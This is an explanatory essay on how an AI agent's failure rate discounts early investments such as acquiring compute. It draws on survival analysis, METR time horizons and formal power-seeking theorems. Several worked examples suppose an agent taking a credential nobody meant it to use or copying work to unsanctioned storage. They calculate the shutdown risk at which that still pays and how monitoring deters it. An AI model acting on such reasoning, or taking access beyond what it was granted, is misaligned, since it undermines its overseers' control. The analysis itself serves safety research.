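# Unreliability as a discount on early instrumental investment by AI agents

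## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by repeatedly acting on a computer or some other environment and reading the result. One action together with the environment's response is a step, and one complete attempt at a task is a run, or trajectory. Agents often fail partway through long runs, and a failure can wipe out the benefit of effort the agent invested early on. One argument is that the risk of failure therefore works like a discount on early investment, and that the discount shrinks as agents become more reliable.

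This spending matters because of an older idea, Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence. As the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow states it, the thesis is that certain means are worth pursuing for a wide range of ends. The usual candidates are money, energy and compute, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats as all-purpose resources that make an agent more effective at whatever ends it has. An agent can therefore have a reason to collect compute even if it doesn't want compute for its own sake.

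Suppose an agent has an eight-hour task, such as rewriting a slow data pipeline. It could start immediately with the compute it has, or spend the first hour obtaining more (finding an idle allocation, filing a request, perhaps borrowing a credential that nobody meant it to use) and then finish the rest faster. That first hour is an instrumental investment, meaning an early action that takes time, gives up reward or adds risk, and whose only benefit is to help with later goals. It is also an acquisitive action because it gains the agent a resource. The argument is that unreliability discourages such investments.

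1. The agent makes an error on some small fraction of its steps, and some errors end the run. Over many steps the chance of a fatal one compounds.
2. The cost of the investment comes early, while the agent is almost certainly still going.
3. The benefit comes late, and only if the run survives until then.
4. So the expected return is lower than it looks to someone who imagines the task going smoothly, and some investments that would pay for a flawless agent do not pay for this one.
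5. As the agent becomes more reliable, the expected return rises, and more of these investments become worth making.

If all five hold, an agent could begin to acquire resources after an upgrade that did nothing except make it blunder less. Its goals could stay exactly as they were. Reliability is certainly moving: by OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of the company's agents on internal research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October. (These are the company's own estimates about its own agents.)

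The argument about unreliability depends on investment having downsides. According to a limited mathematical result in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), adding options to the set an agent can choose from can never lower the best expected value it can reach, if nothing else changes. Extra compute that arrived without any effort or side effects would therefore be harmless at worst. But acquiring a resource takes time and may provoke responses that reduce what the resource is worth. Without such downsides, an investment would be worth making even if it had only a one-in-ten chance of bringing a benefit.

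Compute is a productive investment, meaning it raises later output or shortens the remaining work. An agent can also make a protective investment, such as a backup or a test, which lowers the chance of failing later. Unreliability affects the two differently, since an agent that fails often has more use for a backup than one that never fails. Premise 3 therefore fits compute much better than backups.

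### How small errors compound

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, any wrong step ends the run, and the steps succeed or fail independently, its chance of completing 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step the chance is about 90%, so a small gain in per-step reliability turns a run that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

How much unreliability discounts an investment depends on how many steps the agent must complete before the benefit arrives. An agent that is 99% reliable per step reaches a benefit at step 10 about 90% of the time and one at step 300 about 5% of the time. At 99.9%, it reaches step 300 about 74% of the time. Higher reliability therefore makes slow payoffs much more likely but changes little for quick ones, which were already fairly safe.

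All of this assumes that a wrong step ruins the task, but agents recover from many wrong steps by noticing the mistake and going back. It also assumes that the parts of the work depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour problems are not a thousand-hour task in this sense, because an error in one does not affect the others. Reliability can also vary from step to step. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026), which compares the resources that language models of different sizes use per successful task, allows for this variation and treats constant reliability as a special case.

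The vocabulary for all this comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far. The survival probability is the chance that a run has not yet failed at a given point. If the hazard rate is a constant $\lambda$, survival falls exponentially with the length of the task:

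$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Survival then drops to one half at the half-life, $t = \ln 2 / \lambda$. The agent with 99% reliability per step has a half-life of about 69 steps, and the agent with 99.9% has one of about 693.

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied this model to AI agents. He looked at how often several agents completed software and research tasks of different lengths, and found that a constant hazard rate fitted the decline about as well as the more complicated curve others had fitted to the same data. He judged the fits by eye and asked for a proper statistical comparison. Under a constant hazard rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. An agent that has not yet failed is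 also as likely to fail in the next minute of work at the end of a task as at the start. Whether real agents behave this way is disputed, and Ord claims only that something like it is roughly true.

Given a half-life, we can put numbers on the eight-hour case. Suppose the agent produces one unit of value per hour and keeps what it has produced even if it later fails, an arrangement we call running reward. Getting the extra compute takes the first hour and raises output by a quarter for the remaining seven. An hour's output counts only if the agent survives that hour, and the hour spent getting compute carries the same risk of failure as any other.

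| Half-life of the agent | Expected output without extra compute | Expected output with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 3.96 | 3.90 | −0.06 |
| 8 hours | 5.52 | 5.76 | +0.23 |
| 80 hours | 7.70 | 8.38 | +0.68 |
| Never fails | 8.00 | 8.75 | +0.75 |

The investment is the same in every row, but it is clearly worthwhile for the agent that never fails and a small loss for the agent with a four-hour half-life. The difference is the implicit discount, the loss in expected value of a later benefit because the run may fail before it arrives. The discount also shows in the break-even gain, the smallest benefit that makes an investment worthwhile. The compute must raise the flawless agent's output by a seventh, about 14%, to make up for the lost hour, while the agent with the four-hour half-life needs a gain of about 27%.

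The numbers in the table depend heavily on the choice of running reward. Many tasks instead have end-only reward, which the agent gets only if it completes the whole task. Half a data pipeline, for example, may be worth nothing.

### Time horizons measure tasks, not running time

Half-lives for real agents come mostly from measuring how often agents succeed at tasks that take people different amounts of time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do, times people with relevant skills on a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. It then runs an agent several times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon as the length at which it crosses 80%.

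If the hazard rate is constant, the 50% horizon simply is the half-life. The 80% horizon then has to be about a third as long, because an agent that survives one stretch of work 80% of the time survives three such stretches about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). METR does not assume a constant hazard. Its curve has two adjustable numbers for each agent, the 50% horizon $h$ and a slope $\beta$, and METR (2026), in a March analysis of its modelling choices, gives the horizon at any success rate $p$ as

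$$h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For $p = 0.8$ this comes to $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. With a slope of $\beta = 1$, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A steeper slope brings the two horizons closer together.

An agent's horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, with human working time as the unit. METR says explicitly that it is not the time an agent can run before it breaks down. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) describes the 50% horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon might finish or fail a task that takes a person eight hours within a few hours.

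This changes what "early" and "late" mean in the argument. On Ord's model, risk builds up with the amount of human-equivalent work between the investment and its payoff, and hardly depends on elapsed time. An agent that requests more compute and waits overnight for approval has done almost nothing that could go wrong, while one that spends ten minutes on work that would take a person a day has taken on a day's worth of risk. The hour in the example should therefore also mean an hour of human work. If getting the compute takes one line of code, the downside of investing nearly vanishes, however unreliable the agent is.

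An agent's chance of success on a particular task can be far from 50% even when the task's length matches its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of a little over two hours always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For much of the suite, then, the odds depend on which task the agent has, so an average survival curve will overstate the risk for some investments and understate it for others.

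### Why a chance of ending acts like a discount

Economists met this structure long before there were agents, in the case of a person who does not know how long she will live. The standard treatment goes back to Menahem Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. In Yaari's model, a person's expected lifetime utility is

$$\int_0^\infty s(t)\,\alpha(t)\,u(c(t))\,dt$$

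where $c(t)$ is what she consumes at age $t$, $u$ is the utility she gets from it, $s(t)$ is the probability that she is still alive, and $\alpha(t)$ is her own impatience, the weight she would put on age $t$ even if she were sure of reaching it. The survival probability and the impatience both multiply the same future utility. From the outside they are hard to tell apart. If the risk of death is constant, $s(t)$ is a falling exponential, which is exactly the shape of an ordinary discount.

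Uncertain survival can produce discounting even without impatience. *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, a later economics paper, divides life into periods and writes utility as the sum over periods of survival probability times the utility of consumption, with no other discounting. Its consumer still gives less weight to old age than to next year, only because she may not live that long. Researchers who study impatience in people have similarly suggested that someone who prefers money now may simply suspect that a promised payment will never come.

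In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, a planner or training method usually multiplies reward by a discount factor, gamma ($\gamma$), for each step of delay, so a reward of 1 that arrives $k$ steps late is worth $\gamma^k$. Textbooks often explain gamma as a preference for earlier rewards, but theorists also interpret it as the probability that the process continues for another step. If rewards are not discounted but the process stops with probability $1 - \gamma$ after each one, the probability that it is still going $k$ steps later is $\gamma^k$, so the expected total reward equals the discounted total. Some researchers also let the discount differ from one transition to the next, which allows them to represent the end of a task as a transition with a discount of zero.

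On this reading, 99% reliability per step has the same effect as a discount factor (gamma) of 0.99. If a planner already uses a gamma of 0.99 and also fails at 1% of steps, the two factors multiply, as in Yaari's integral, to give about 0.98.

Gamma also appears in the debate about power-seeking AI, for the same reason. In work on idealised agents, Alexander Turner and colleagues conjectured that when gamma is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents in the same environment. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes the conjecture and notes that Turner and colleagues offer little argument for it. The condition on gamma is still suggestive, because if a high failure rate counts as a lower gamma, an unreliable agent is far from the range the conjecture covers, and each gain in reliability moves it closer.

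The analogy with Yaari's consumer is imperfect, because she loses only her future consumption when she dies. If an agent is rewarded only at the end of its task and fails in the seventh hour, it also gets nothing for the first six.

### Reckoning agents and trained policies

The argument so far shows which investments would be worth making, but not how this comes to affect an agent's behaviour. That can happen in two quite different ways.

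An agent might estimate its chance of finishing the remaining work, weigh the benefit of extra compute against the hour needed to get it, and decline if the benefit was too small. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents of roughly this kind in a mathematical model where the process can end if the agent's resources run out. The agents had a risk-neutral utility function, but their behaviour still changed when resources were low. Long horizons then generally made them cautious, and short horizons made them take risks. This is more complicated than a uniform discount, which would only make them care less about later rewards. The model assumes perfect rationality, so it shows what the incentives are but not whether a language model would follow them.

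Alternatively, training can produce this discount without the agent estimating its own reliability. A reinforcement-learning method plays out many runs, scores them, and makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. If runs that begin by acquiring compute mostly fail before the compute becomes useful, their average score will be no better than that of runs that start on the task immediately, and training will not make this opening more common. The resulting policy (a rule, usually inside a neural network, that maps situations to actions) behaves as though it discounted the future. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models agents in a similar way. It gives each one an "effective discount factor" and says explicitly that this is a parameter of the policy and not a feeling. It adds that the software around the agent can shift the parameter, for example by letting the agent keep its memory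 for longer. Treating the discount as a parameter is a convenient modelling assumption.

The two routes lead to different behavior when reliability changes. Suppose a developer finishes training an agent and then adds automatic checkpoints, so that most errors no longer end the run. An agent that estimates its chance of success and knows about the checkpoints should immediately find early investment more attractive. A trained policy would keep the habits it learned when errors ended the run, at least until it was retrained. Overconfidence also affects the two routes differently, because an agent that believes it will almost certainly succeed applies almost no discount, whatever its record, while a trained policy's discount depends only on its record in training.

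Many current agents probably combine the two, since reinforcement learning shaped their habits and they also write out plans before they act. This makes their behaviour hard to interpret. When such an agent skips the extra compute and writes that the task might fail before the compute becomes useful, that may be its real reason, or it may be a plausible explanation for a choice that training had already settled.

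## The calculation: when the risk of failure discounts an investment and when it does not

An agent that forecasts its own chances and a policy that training has shaped both face the same underlying sums, and the answer depends mostly on how the reward arrives. The eight-hour task from the opening example is enough to work this out. The agent can start on the task immediately or spend the first hour on an investment. Its hazard rate is constant and its half-life is $h$ hours of human work, so its chance of surviving any one hour is

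$$x = 2^{-1/h}$$

which comes to 71% for a half-life of two hours and 96% for a half-life of 16. Apart from results that carry a source's name, the figures that follow are original arithmetic from these assumptions and not measurements of any agent. (Real hazard rates may drift as a task goes on, which would change the numbers.)

### Reward that the agent keeps

Under running reward, at one unit of output per hour, an agent that starts immediately and has eight hours to work in can expect $x + x^2 + \dots + x^8$ units. If it invests first, it gives up the unit it would probably have earned in the first hour, and every later hour yields $1 + g$ units instead of one. The investment breaks even when the extra output equals the unit it gave up:

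$$g\,(x^2 + x^3 + \dots + x^8) = x \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \frac{1}{x + x^2 + \dots + x^7}$$

The break-even gain is the one hour spent divided by the number of productive hours the agent can expect after completing the investment. That number is seven for a flawless agent and about 2.2 for an agent with a two-hour half-life.

| Half-life | Expected productive hours after investing | Break-even gain, eight-hour task | Break-even gain, endless task |
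|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 0.33 | 300% | 300% |
| 2 hours | 2.2 | 45% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 3.7 | 27% | 19% |
| 16 hours | 5.9 | 17% | 4% |
| 64 hours | 6.7 | 15% | 1% |
| Never fails | 7 | 14% | 0% |

On the eight-hour task, the break-even gain changes most when the agent is unreliable. Lengthening the half-life from half an hour to two hours cuts it from 300% to 45%, whereas going from 16 hours to perfect reliability only cuts it from 17% to 14%. Once an agent's half-life is much longer than the task, further improvements in reliability hardly affect its reasons to invest.

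The last column shows the effect of a longer task. A flawless agent on a very long task should make almost any lasting investment, because it has many hours in which to recover the time spent. An agent with a two-hour half-life will probably fail within a few hours however long the task is, so its break-even gain stays above 41%. Small improvements become worth an hour's work only when reliability and task length increase together.

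In this case the hazard has the same effect as the discount factor gamma. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) showed in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that every policy has the same value in an environment with a hazard as in one with the matching discount. An agent with a two-hour half-life should therefore make the same choices as one that never fails but multiplies reward by 0.71 for each hour of delay.

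Fedus and colleagues assume that every action carries the same hazard, so the agent can't make failure more or less likely, and that the agent collects nothing after a failure. Their equivalence therefore doesn't cover an investment that changes the hazard or one whose benefit survives a failure.

The result also assumes a known hazard. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, asks what happens when the hazard is uncertain. If the uncertainty over $\lambda$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $k$, the average chance of surviving to time $t$ is

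$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1 + kt}$$

which falls more slowly than an exponential does. Suppose an agent's hazard on a new task is on average that of a two-hour half-life, but the task may turn out to be much easier or much harder. Putting this curve into the break-even sum lowers the required gain from 45% to 27%. The reason is that an agent which gets through the first hour has probably drawn an easy task, and will then be around for a long time to use the investment. METR's GPT-5 results, in which the agent always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others of the same length, suggest that this sort of uncertainty is common. So anyone who plugs an average half-life into the simple formula will probably overstate how much failure discourages early investment.

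The length of the investment matters at least as much as the half-life. If the investment takes six minutes of work instead of an hour, the agent with the two-hour half-life needs a gain of about 4% and the flawless agent needs about 1%. The unreliable agent still needs a gain three times as large, but both thresholds are so low that most useful resources would meet them.

### Reward only for the finished task

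Under end-only reward, an agent that starts eight hours of work immediately has a chance of $x^8$ of earning anything, where $x$ is its chance of getting through an hour without failing. If it could instead spend an hour obtaining enough compute to halve the work, the run would take five hours and its chance of finishing would be $x^5$. Since $x^5$ is larger than $x^8$ when $x$ is between zero and one, the investment raises the chance of reward for any agent that sometimes fails.

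| Half-life | Chance of finishing without investing | Chance of finishing after investing | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 3.1% | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| 2 hours | 6.3% | 17.7% | 11.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 hours | 25.0% | 42.0% | 17.0 | 1.7 |
| 8 hours | 50.0% | 64.8% | 14.8 | 1.3 |
| 16 hours | 70.7% | 80.5% | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 64 hours | 91.7% | 94.7% | 3.0 | 1.03 |

The gain $x^5 - x^8$ peaks at about 17 percentage points when $x^3 = 5/8$, which corresponds to a half-life of about 4.4 hours. An agent with a shorter half-life will probably fail even with the extra compute, and one with a longer half-life would probably have finished without it. The relative gain has no peak and keeps growing as reliability falls. The extra compute multiplies the worst agent's chance of success by eight and the best agent's by 1.03.

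The hazard still discounts later rewards here, as in the previous case, but the result differs because of what the agent gives up by investing. Under running reward, it gives up an hour of early output, which it would very likely have collected, for later output that it may never reach. Under end-only reward, it has no early output to give up. All of the reward comes at the end, so a strong discount on late rewards is a reason to invest when, as in this case, investing is the quickest way to finish.

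The modest compute from the opening table gives a direct comparison. It made the agent a quarter faster, and for an agent with a four-hour half-life under running reward it was a small loss. Under end-only reward the same compute cuts the eight hours of work to 6.4, and with the hour of acquisition the run takes 7.4 hours. The chance of finishing rises from 25.0% to 27.7%. In general the speed-up has to satisfy

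$$1 + \frac{8}{1+g} < 8$$

which means $g$ must exceed one seventh, about 14%, at every half-life. That is exactly the threshold for a flawless agent under running reward. Unreliability makes no difference at all to whether the investment is worthwhile, only to how much it helps.

Unreliability does discount an investment that improves the result without shortening the work. Suppose the agent spends the hour obtaining a richer dataset, which raises the finished pipeline's reward by a fraction $b$ but still leaves eight hours of building. The run now lasts nine hours, and the investment is worthwhile only if $(1+b)\,x^9 > x^8$, or $b > 1/x - 1$. An agent with a two-hour half-life needs the dataset to add 41% to the final reward, and one with a 16-hour half-life needs it to add about 4%. For a flawless agent, any improvement is enough. So under end-only reward, whether unreliability discounts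 an investment depends on whether the investment makes the run longer or shorter.

The result changes again if acquiring the compute also lowers the agent's score by a tenth of the reward for the whole task, whether or not the agent finishes. The investment is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of finishing by more than ten percentage points, which happens for half-lives between about 1.8 and 15.6 hours. An agent whose half-life rose steadily from one hour to 20 would start acquiring compute and later stop.

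Real work often comes close to the end-only case. Toby Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* bases its constant hazard rate on the idea that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried nine agent systems and found that most ran every step before the user could confirm anything, so one early mistake could mean starting again. But a user who keeps and uses the good half of a failed run is giving something like running reward. For a trained agent, the reward that counts is the one used in training, which may not follow either pattern exactly.

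### Investments that make failure less likely

A protective investment changes the hazard, which breaks one of the conditions for the equivalence with discounting. Suppose again that the agent earns running reward over a window of eight hours, and that it spends the first hour writing tests that halve its hazard rate for the other seven. Its half-life doubles after that hour. If its half-life starts at two hours, its expected output is 2.63 units with the tests and 2.26 without them. If its half-life starts at 16 hours, the tests lower its expected output from 6.62 to 6.15. The more reliable agent would most likely have survived anyway, so it gives up an hour of nearly certain output to avoid a small risk.

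These totals count an hour's output only if the agent survives the whole hour. If it keeps all its output up to the moment of failure, the totals are 2.87 with the tests and 2.71 without them at a half-life of two hours, and 6.22 and 6.76 at 16 hours. The margins change, but the total is still higher with the tests at two hours and without them at 16.

Writing tests can lower the expected output of a very unreliable agent. With a half-life of half an hour, the agent has only a one-in-four chance of getting through the hour it spends writing them, and its expected output falls from 0.33 units to 0.25. Counting by whole hours, writing tests raises expected output for half-lives between roughly 0.8 and 6.6 hours. Counting continuously, the range is about 1.3 to 4.9 hours. Below the range, the agent is too likely to fail before it benefits from the tests, and above it, the agent is too reliable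 to need them.

*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. An alarm makes burglary less likely, while a safe limits what the burglar can take. Tests are self-protection. A backup is closer to self-insurance for a single error, but for the whole run it acts as self-protection, because it lowers the chance that an error will be fatal.

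Their model of self-protection is short enough to write out. As Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, presents it, someone with wealth $w_0$ faces a possible loss $\ell$, and spending $e$ reduces the probability of the loss to $p(e)$. Their expected utility is

$$p(e)\,u(w_0 - e - \ell) + (1 - p(e))\,u(w_0 - e)$$

For someone who cares only about the average outcome, this becomes $w_0 - e - p(e)\,\ell$, and another dollar of protection is worthwhile if it lowers the expected loss by more than a dollar. Protection fails this test for an agent with a 16-hour half-life because its probability of loss is already too low to reduce by much. Unlike Ehrlich and Becker's homeowner, the agent in the example can also fail while it is still fitting the alarm. Peter describes a later version, closer to the agent's position, in which people pay for protection today against a loss tomorrow,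 but they are still certain to live through today.

Another variant in Peter's survey resembles end-only reward. The person pays for protection only if things go well, as with a lawyer who charges nothing for a lost case. The expected cost of an extra dollar of protection is therefore $1 - p$, which is lowest for the person most likely to lose. Similarly, an agent with end-only reward loses nothing by spending an hour on preparation in a run that was going to fail anyway. If it spends an hour on tests that halve the hazard for the next eight hours of work, it faces as much risk as in five ordinary hours, so its chance of finishing is $x^5$. Compute that halves the work gives the same chance, so the table for end-only reward applies unchanged.

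An agent can also buy protection in small pieces by saving its progress every so often and returning to the last save after an error. Engineers who run large computers have had a formula for this since the 1970s. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a simple derivation. Let $T_f$ be the average time between failures, $T_s$ the time to save, $T_c$ the interval between saves and $T_r$ the time to recover. Between one failure and the next, the system makes $T_f/T_c$ saves, and when the failure comes it loses on average half an interval of work. The time lost per failure is

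$$\frac{T_f}{T_c}\,T_s + \frac{T_c}{2} + T_r$$

and the interval that minimises it is $T_c = \sqrt{2\,T_f\,T_s}$. With a save that takes 30 seconds, the best interval is a little under eight minutes when failures come every hour and about 11 minutes when they come every two hours.

For the agent in the example, the average time between failures is the half-life divided by $\ln 2$, or about 1.44 half-lives. If a save takes a minute, the agent with a two-hour half-life should save about every 19 minutes, and the one with a 16-hour half-life about every 53 minutes. So a half-life eight times longer cuts the number of saves by a factor of less than three. Protective work of this kind declines gradually as agents improve, whereas work on the tests stops altogether at a definite point.

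There is some evidence that the checkpoint formula carries over to language-model agents. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derived a version of it for agents that roll back to their last verified state, and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They fixed their forecasts on one set of data and checked them on another, and at every price of verification they tried, the forecast identified the interval that proved cheapest. The test was favourable in one respect, because an ordinary program could check each segment of the work. Without any such check, the work needed for reliability grows faster than the length of the task. In a family of tasks that Zhao and colleagues constructed, where nothing later reveals an earlier mistake, the number of model calls needed to finish $n$ dependent steps with a given chance of success grows in proportion to $n \log n$. With a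 perfect check on each step, it grows in proportion to $n$.

The older formula also has trouble with undetected errors. Saxena and colleagues find that when a system takes longer to notice an error than the usual interval between saves, the best interval becomes slightly longer than the delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) models the delay as random and derives an interval that does not depend on the average delay. It isn't clear which result is the better guide for agents, which may never notice some of their mistakes.

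People can do the checking instead. Zhou and colleagues built a model that decides when an agent should stop and ask its user to confirm the work so far, weighing the interruption against the time needed to redo steps if an error is found late. In a study with 48 participants, confirming at intermediate points rather than only at the end cut task completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. They put the accuracy of agents at the time at around 30% on multi-step benchmarks. If the calculation above is right, the saving should shrink as agents improve, until the interruptions take more time than they save.

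Protecting a run is not always harmless. An agent could obtain a second compute allocation in case the first disappears, or copy its work to storage that nobody gave it. Here unreliability gives the agent a reason to acquire resources, so an argument that treats the risk of failure only as a discount on acquisition would miss these cases.

### When the acquisition itself might end the run

So far the investment has cost the agent time. Taking a credential that nobody meant it to use could also lead someone to notice and shut the run down. Let $q$ be the chance that this happens, and suppose it is the same for every agent however reliable. Under end-only reward, with compute that halves the work, the agent finishes with probability $(1-q)\,x^5$ if it takes the credential and $x^8$ if it doesn't. The highest risk it can accept is

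$$q = 1 - x^3$$

The highest chance of shutdown at which taking the credential is still worthwhile is 88% for an agent with a one-hour half-life, 23% at eight hours and 3% at 64 hours. The least reliable agent had a 0.4% chance of finishing without the credential, so it loses almost nothing even if shutdown is nearly certain. The most reliable agent would very probably have finished without it, and taking it puts that success at risk to raise the chance of finishing by three percentage points.

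This reverses the original argument. If the chance of a shutdown is 10%, the credential is worth taking for an agent with a half-life of up to about 20 hours. Upgrading the agent past that point removes the incentive, even if its goals and the monitoring stay the same. Weak monitoring might therefore deter a reliable agent but have no effect on an unreliable one. The rational agents in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* similarly tended to take more risks when they had little time left.

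This result reverses under running reward. For an agent with a half-life of four hours, acquiring the compute that raises output by a quarter is a loss even with no risk of a shutdown. The highest shutdown risk the agent can accept is about 4% at a half-life of eight hours, about 8% at 80 hours, and just under 9% if the agent is flawless. This limit equals the profit from investing as a share of the output the agent expects if it invests, and that share grows with reliability.

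The result also depends on the assumption that the agent loses no more than the current run in a shutdown. Suppose the developer withdraws the agent afterwards, and that this is as bad for the agent as losing the reward for a whole task. With a 10% chance of a shutdown, the credential is then worth taking only for half-lives between about 2.1 and 6.7 hours, even under end-only reward, since even an agent with almost no chance of finishing the task has something to lose. A more reliable agent may also be better at not setting off alarms, in which case $q$ falls as $h$ rises and part of the original argument holds again.

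### Assets that outlast a failed run

The equivalence with discounting also requires that failure end all further benefit from the investment. But a credential in a file, a larger quota on an account or notes in persistent memory may still be available when the agent starts again.

Suppose the agent has an eight-hour window under running reward. If it fails, it loses only that hour's output and restarts at the beginning of the next hour. Without investing, it expects $8x$ units of output. If the extra compute belongs to the session and is lost at the first failure, the break-even gain is the same as without restarts, 45% for a half-life of two hours. This is because the benefit ends just as early, even though the agent keeps working.

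If the compute survives failures, the agent obtains it with probability $x$ in the first hour and then has seven hours in which to use it. (For simplicity, it doesn't try again if the first attempt fails.) Its expected output is $7x(1 + xg)$, which beats $8x$ when

$$g > \frac{1}{7x}$$

The break-even gain is now 20% for a half-life of two hours, 57% instead of 300% for half an hour, and 15% instead of 17% for 16 hours. The only remaining discount comes from the risk of failing during the acquisition itself. The calculation therefore depends on the asset's survival, and the agent's half-life is a good substitute for it only when the asset and the agent end together.

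Retries have a stronger effect under end-only reward. Suppose the agent starts again from scratch after each failure and keeps trying until it finishes. With a hazard rate $\lambda$ and $w$ hours of work, an attempt lasts $(1 - e^{-\lambda w})/\lambda$ hours on average before it ends one way or the other, and the agent needs $e^{\lambda w}$ attempts on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected total time:

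$$\frac{e^{\lambda w} - 1}{\lambda}$$

| Half-life | Expected hours without investing | With compute that vanishes at each failure | With compute that survives failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 43.3 | 13.4 | 9.9 |
| 16 hours | 9.6 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Never fails | 8.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Lasting compute saves the agent with a two-hour half-life about 33 hours of work and the flawless agent three. The unreliable agent has far more repeated work to speed up, so it has the stronger reason to acquire compute. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* works with the same kind of expected time and finds that the best strategy for a long piece of work is to divide it into equal chunks and save after each. Acquiring lasting compute has a similar effect to saving after the first hour, because the agent never has to repeat that hour once the acquisition succeeds.

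These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the agent can't do a task at all, retries only add hours, and an asset helps only if it makes the agent able to do the task. The figures also assume that the agent takes later attempts into account. An agent that plans for the whole project does, but a trained policy may not if training scores each run separately.

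Developers partly control whether assets persist. If they wipe the environment and revoke credentials after each run, later attempts can't benefit from what earlier ones acquired. Under running reward, this restores the full discount on acquisition and most strongly discourages the agents that fail most often. Under end-only reward, wiping is a weaker deterrent, because acquiring compute still cuts the expected time from 43 hours to 13 even if the compute is lost at each failure.

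### Which way reliability pushes

Greater reliability strengthens the case for investing when a failure would destroy the benefit and the agent has to give up reward that it would have kept, or make its run longer, to get that benefit. In other cases, greater reliability has a mixed effect on the case for investing or weakens it.

| Reward | Investment | Effect of rising reliability on the case for investing | Figures |
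|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Raises later output | Stronger | Break-even gain 300% at a half-life of 0.5 hours, 45% at 2, 17% at 16, 14% with no failures |
| End-only | Halves the work | Pays at every half-life; gain rises, then falls | 3 points at 1 hour, 17 at about 4.4, 3 at 64 |
| End-only | Improves the result, adds an hour | Stronger | Break-even improvement 41% at 2 hours, 4% at 16 |
| Running | Halves the hazard rate | Stronger, then weaker | Pays between about 0.8 and 6.6 hours |
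| End-only | Halves the work, fixed chance of a shutdown | Weaker | Highest acceptable risk 88% at 1 hour, 23% at 8, 3% at 64 |
| Running | Raises output by a quarter, fixed chance of a shutdown | Stronger | Highest acceptable risk zero at 4 hours, 4% at 8, 8% at 80 |
| Running, with restarts | Raises later output and survives failures | Slightly stronger | Break-even gain 20% at 2 hours, 15% at 16 |
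| End-only, with retries | Halves the work and survives failures | Weaker | Saves 33 hours at a half-life of 2, 4 at 16, 3 with no failures |

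## Formal theory: patience, planning and the pursuit of power

The break-even calculations all concerned one agent with one known task. The formal literature on power-seeking examines how often, across many possible goals, an agent does best by gathering resources or keeping its options open. The discount factor gamma appears explicitly in its theorems, so they are also theorems about reliability if a risk of failure can stand in for gamma.

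### Optimal behaviour at different values of gamma

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies finite Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states that each carry a reward. An optimal policy maximizes the discounted sum of rewards. The main theorems of an early draft covered only agents that do not discount, and assumed that every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The final version, from 2021, drops that assumption and adds results for lower values of the discount factor $\gamma$. The results below come from the final version.

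The key term in this theory is "most", which is defined by counting. One action tends to be optimal compared with another if, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many of all the ways of shuffling those rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second. Every shuffle counts equally, although a developer is much likelier to choose some reward functions than others.

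Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

where $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best discounted total the agent can get from $s$ under reward function $R$, and the average runs over many reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for merely starting there, and the factor in front keeps the number finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

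| Result in the final version | Condition on the environment | Values of $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| States with more options tend to have more POWER (Proposition 6.6) | The futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from the other | All, from 0 to 1 |
| Keeping options open tends to be optimal (Proposition 6.9) | The futures after one action include a relabelled copy of those after the other, and the agent can reach the states behind the two actions only by taking one of them | All, from 0 to 1 |
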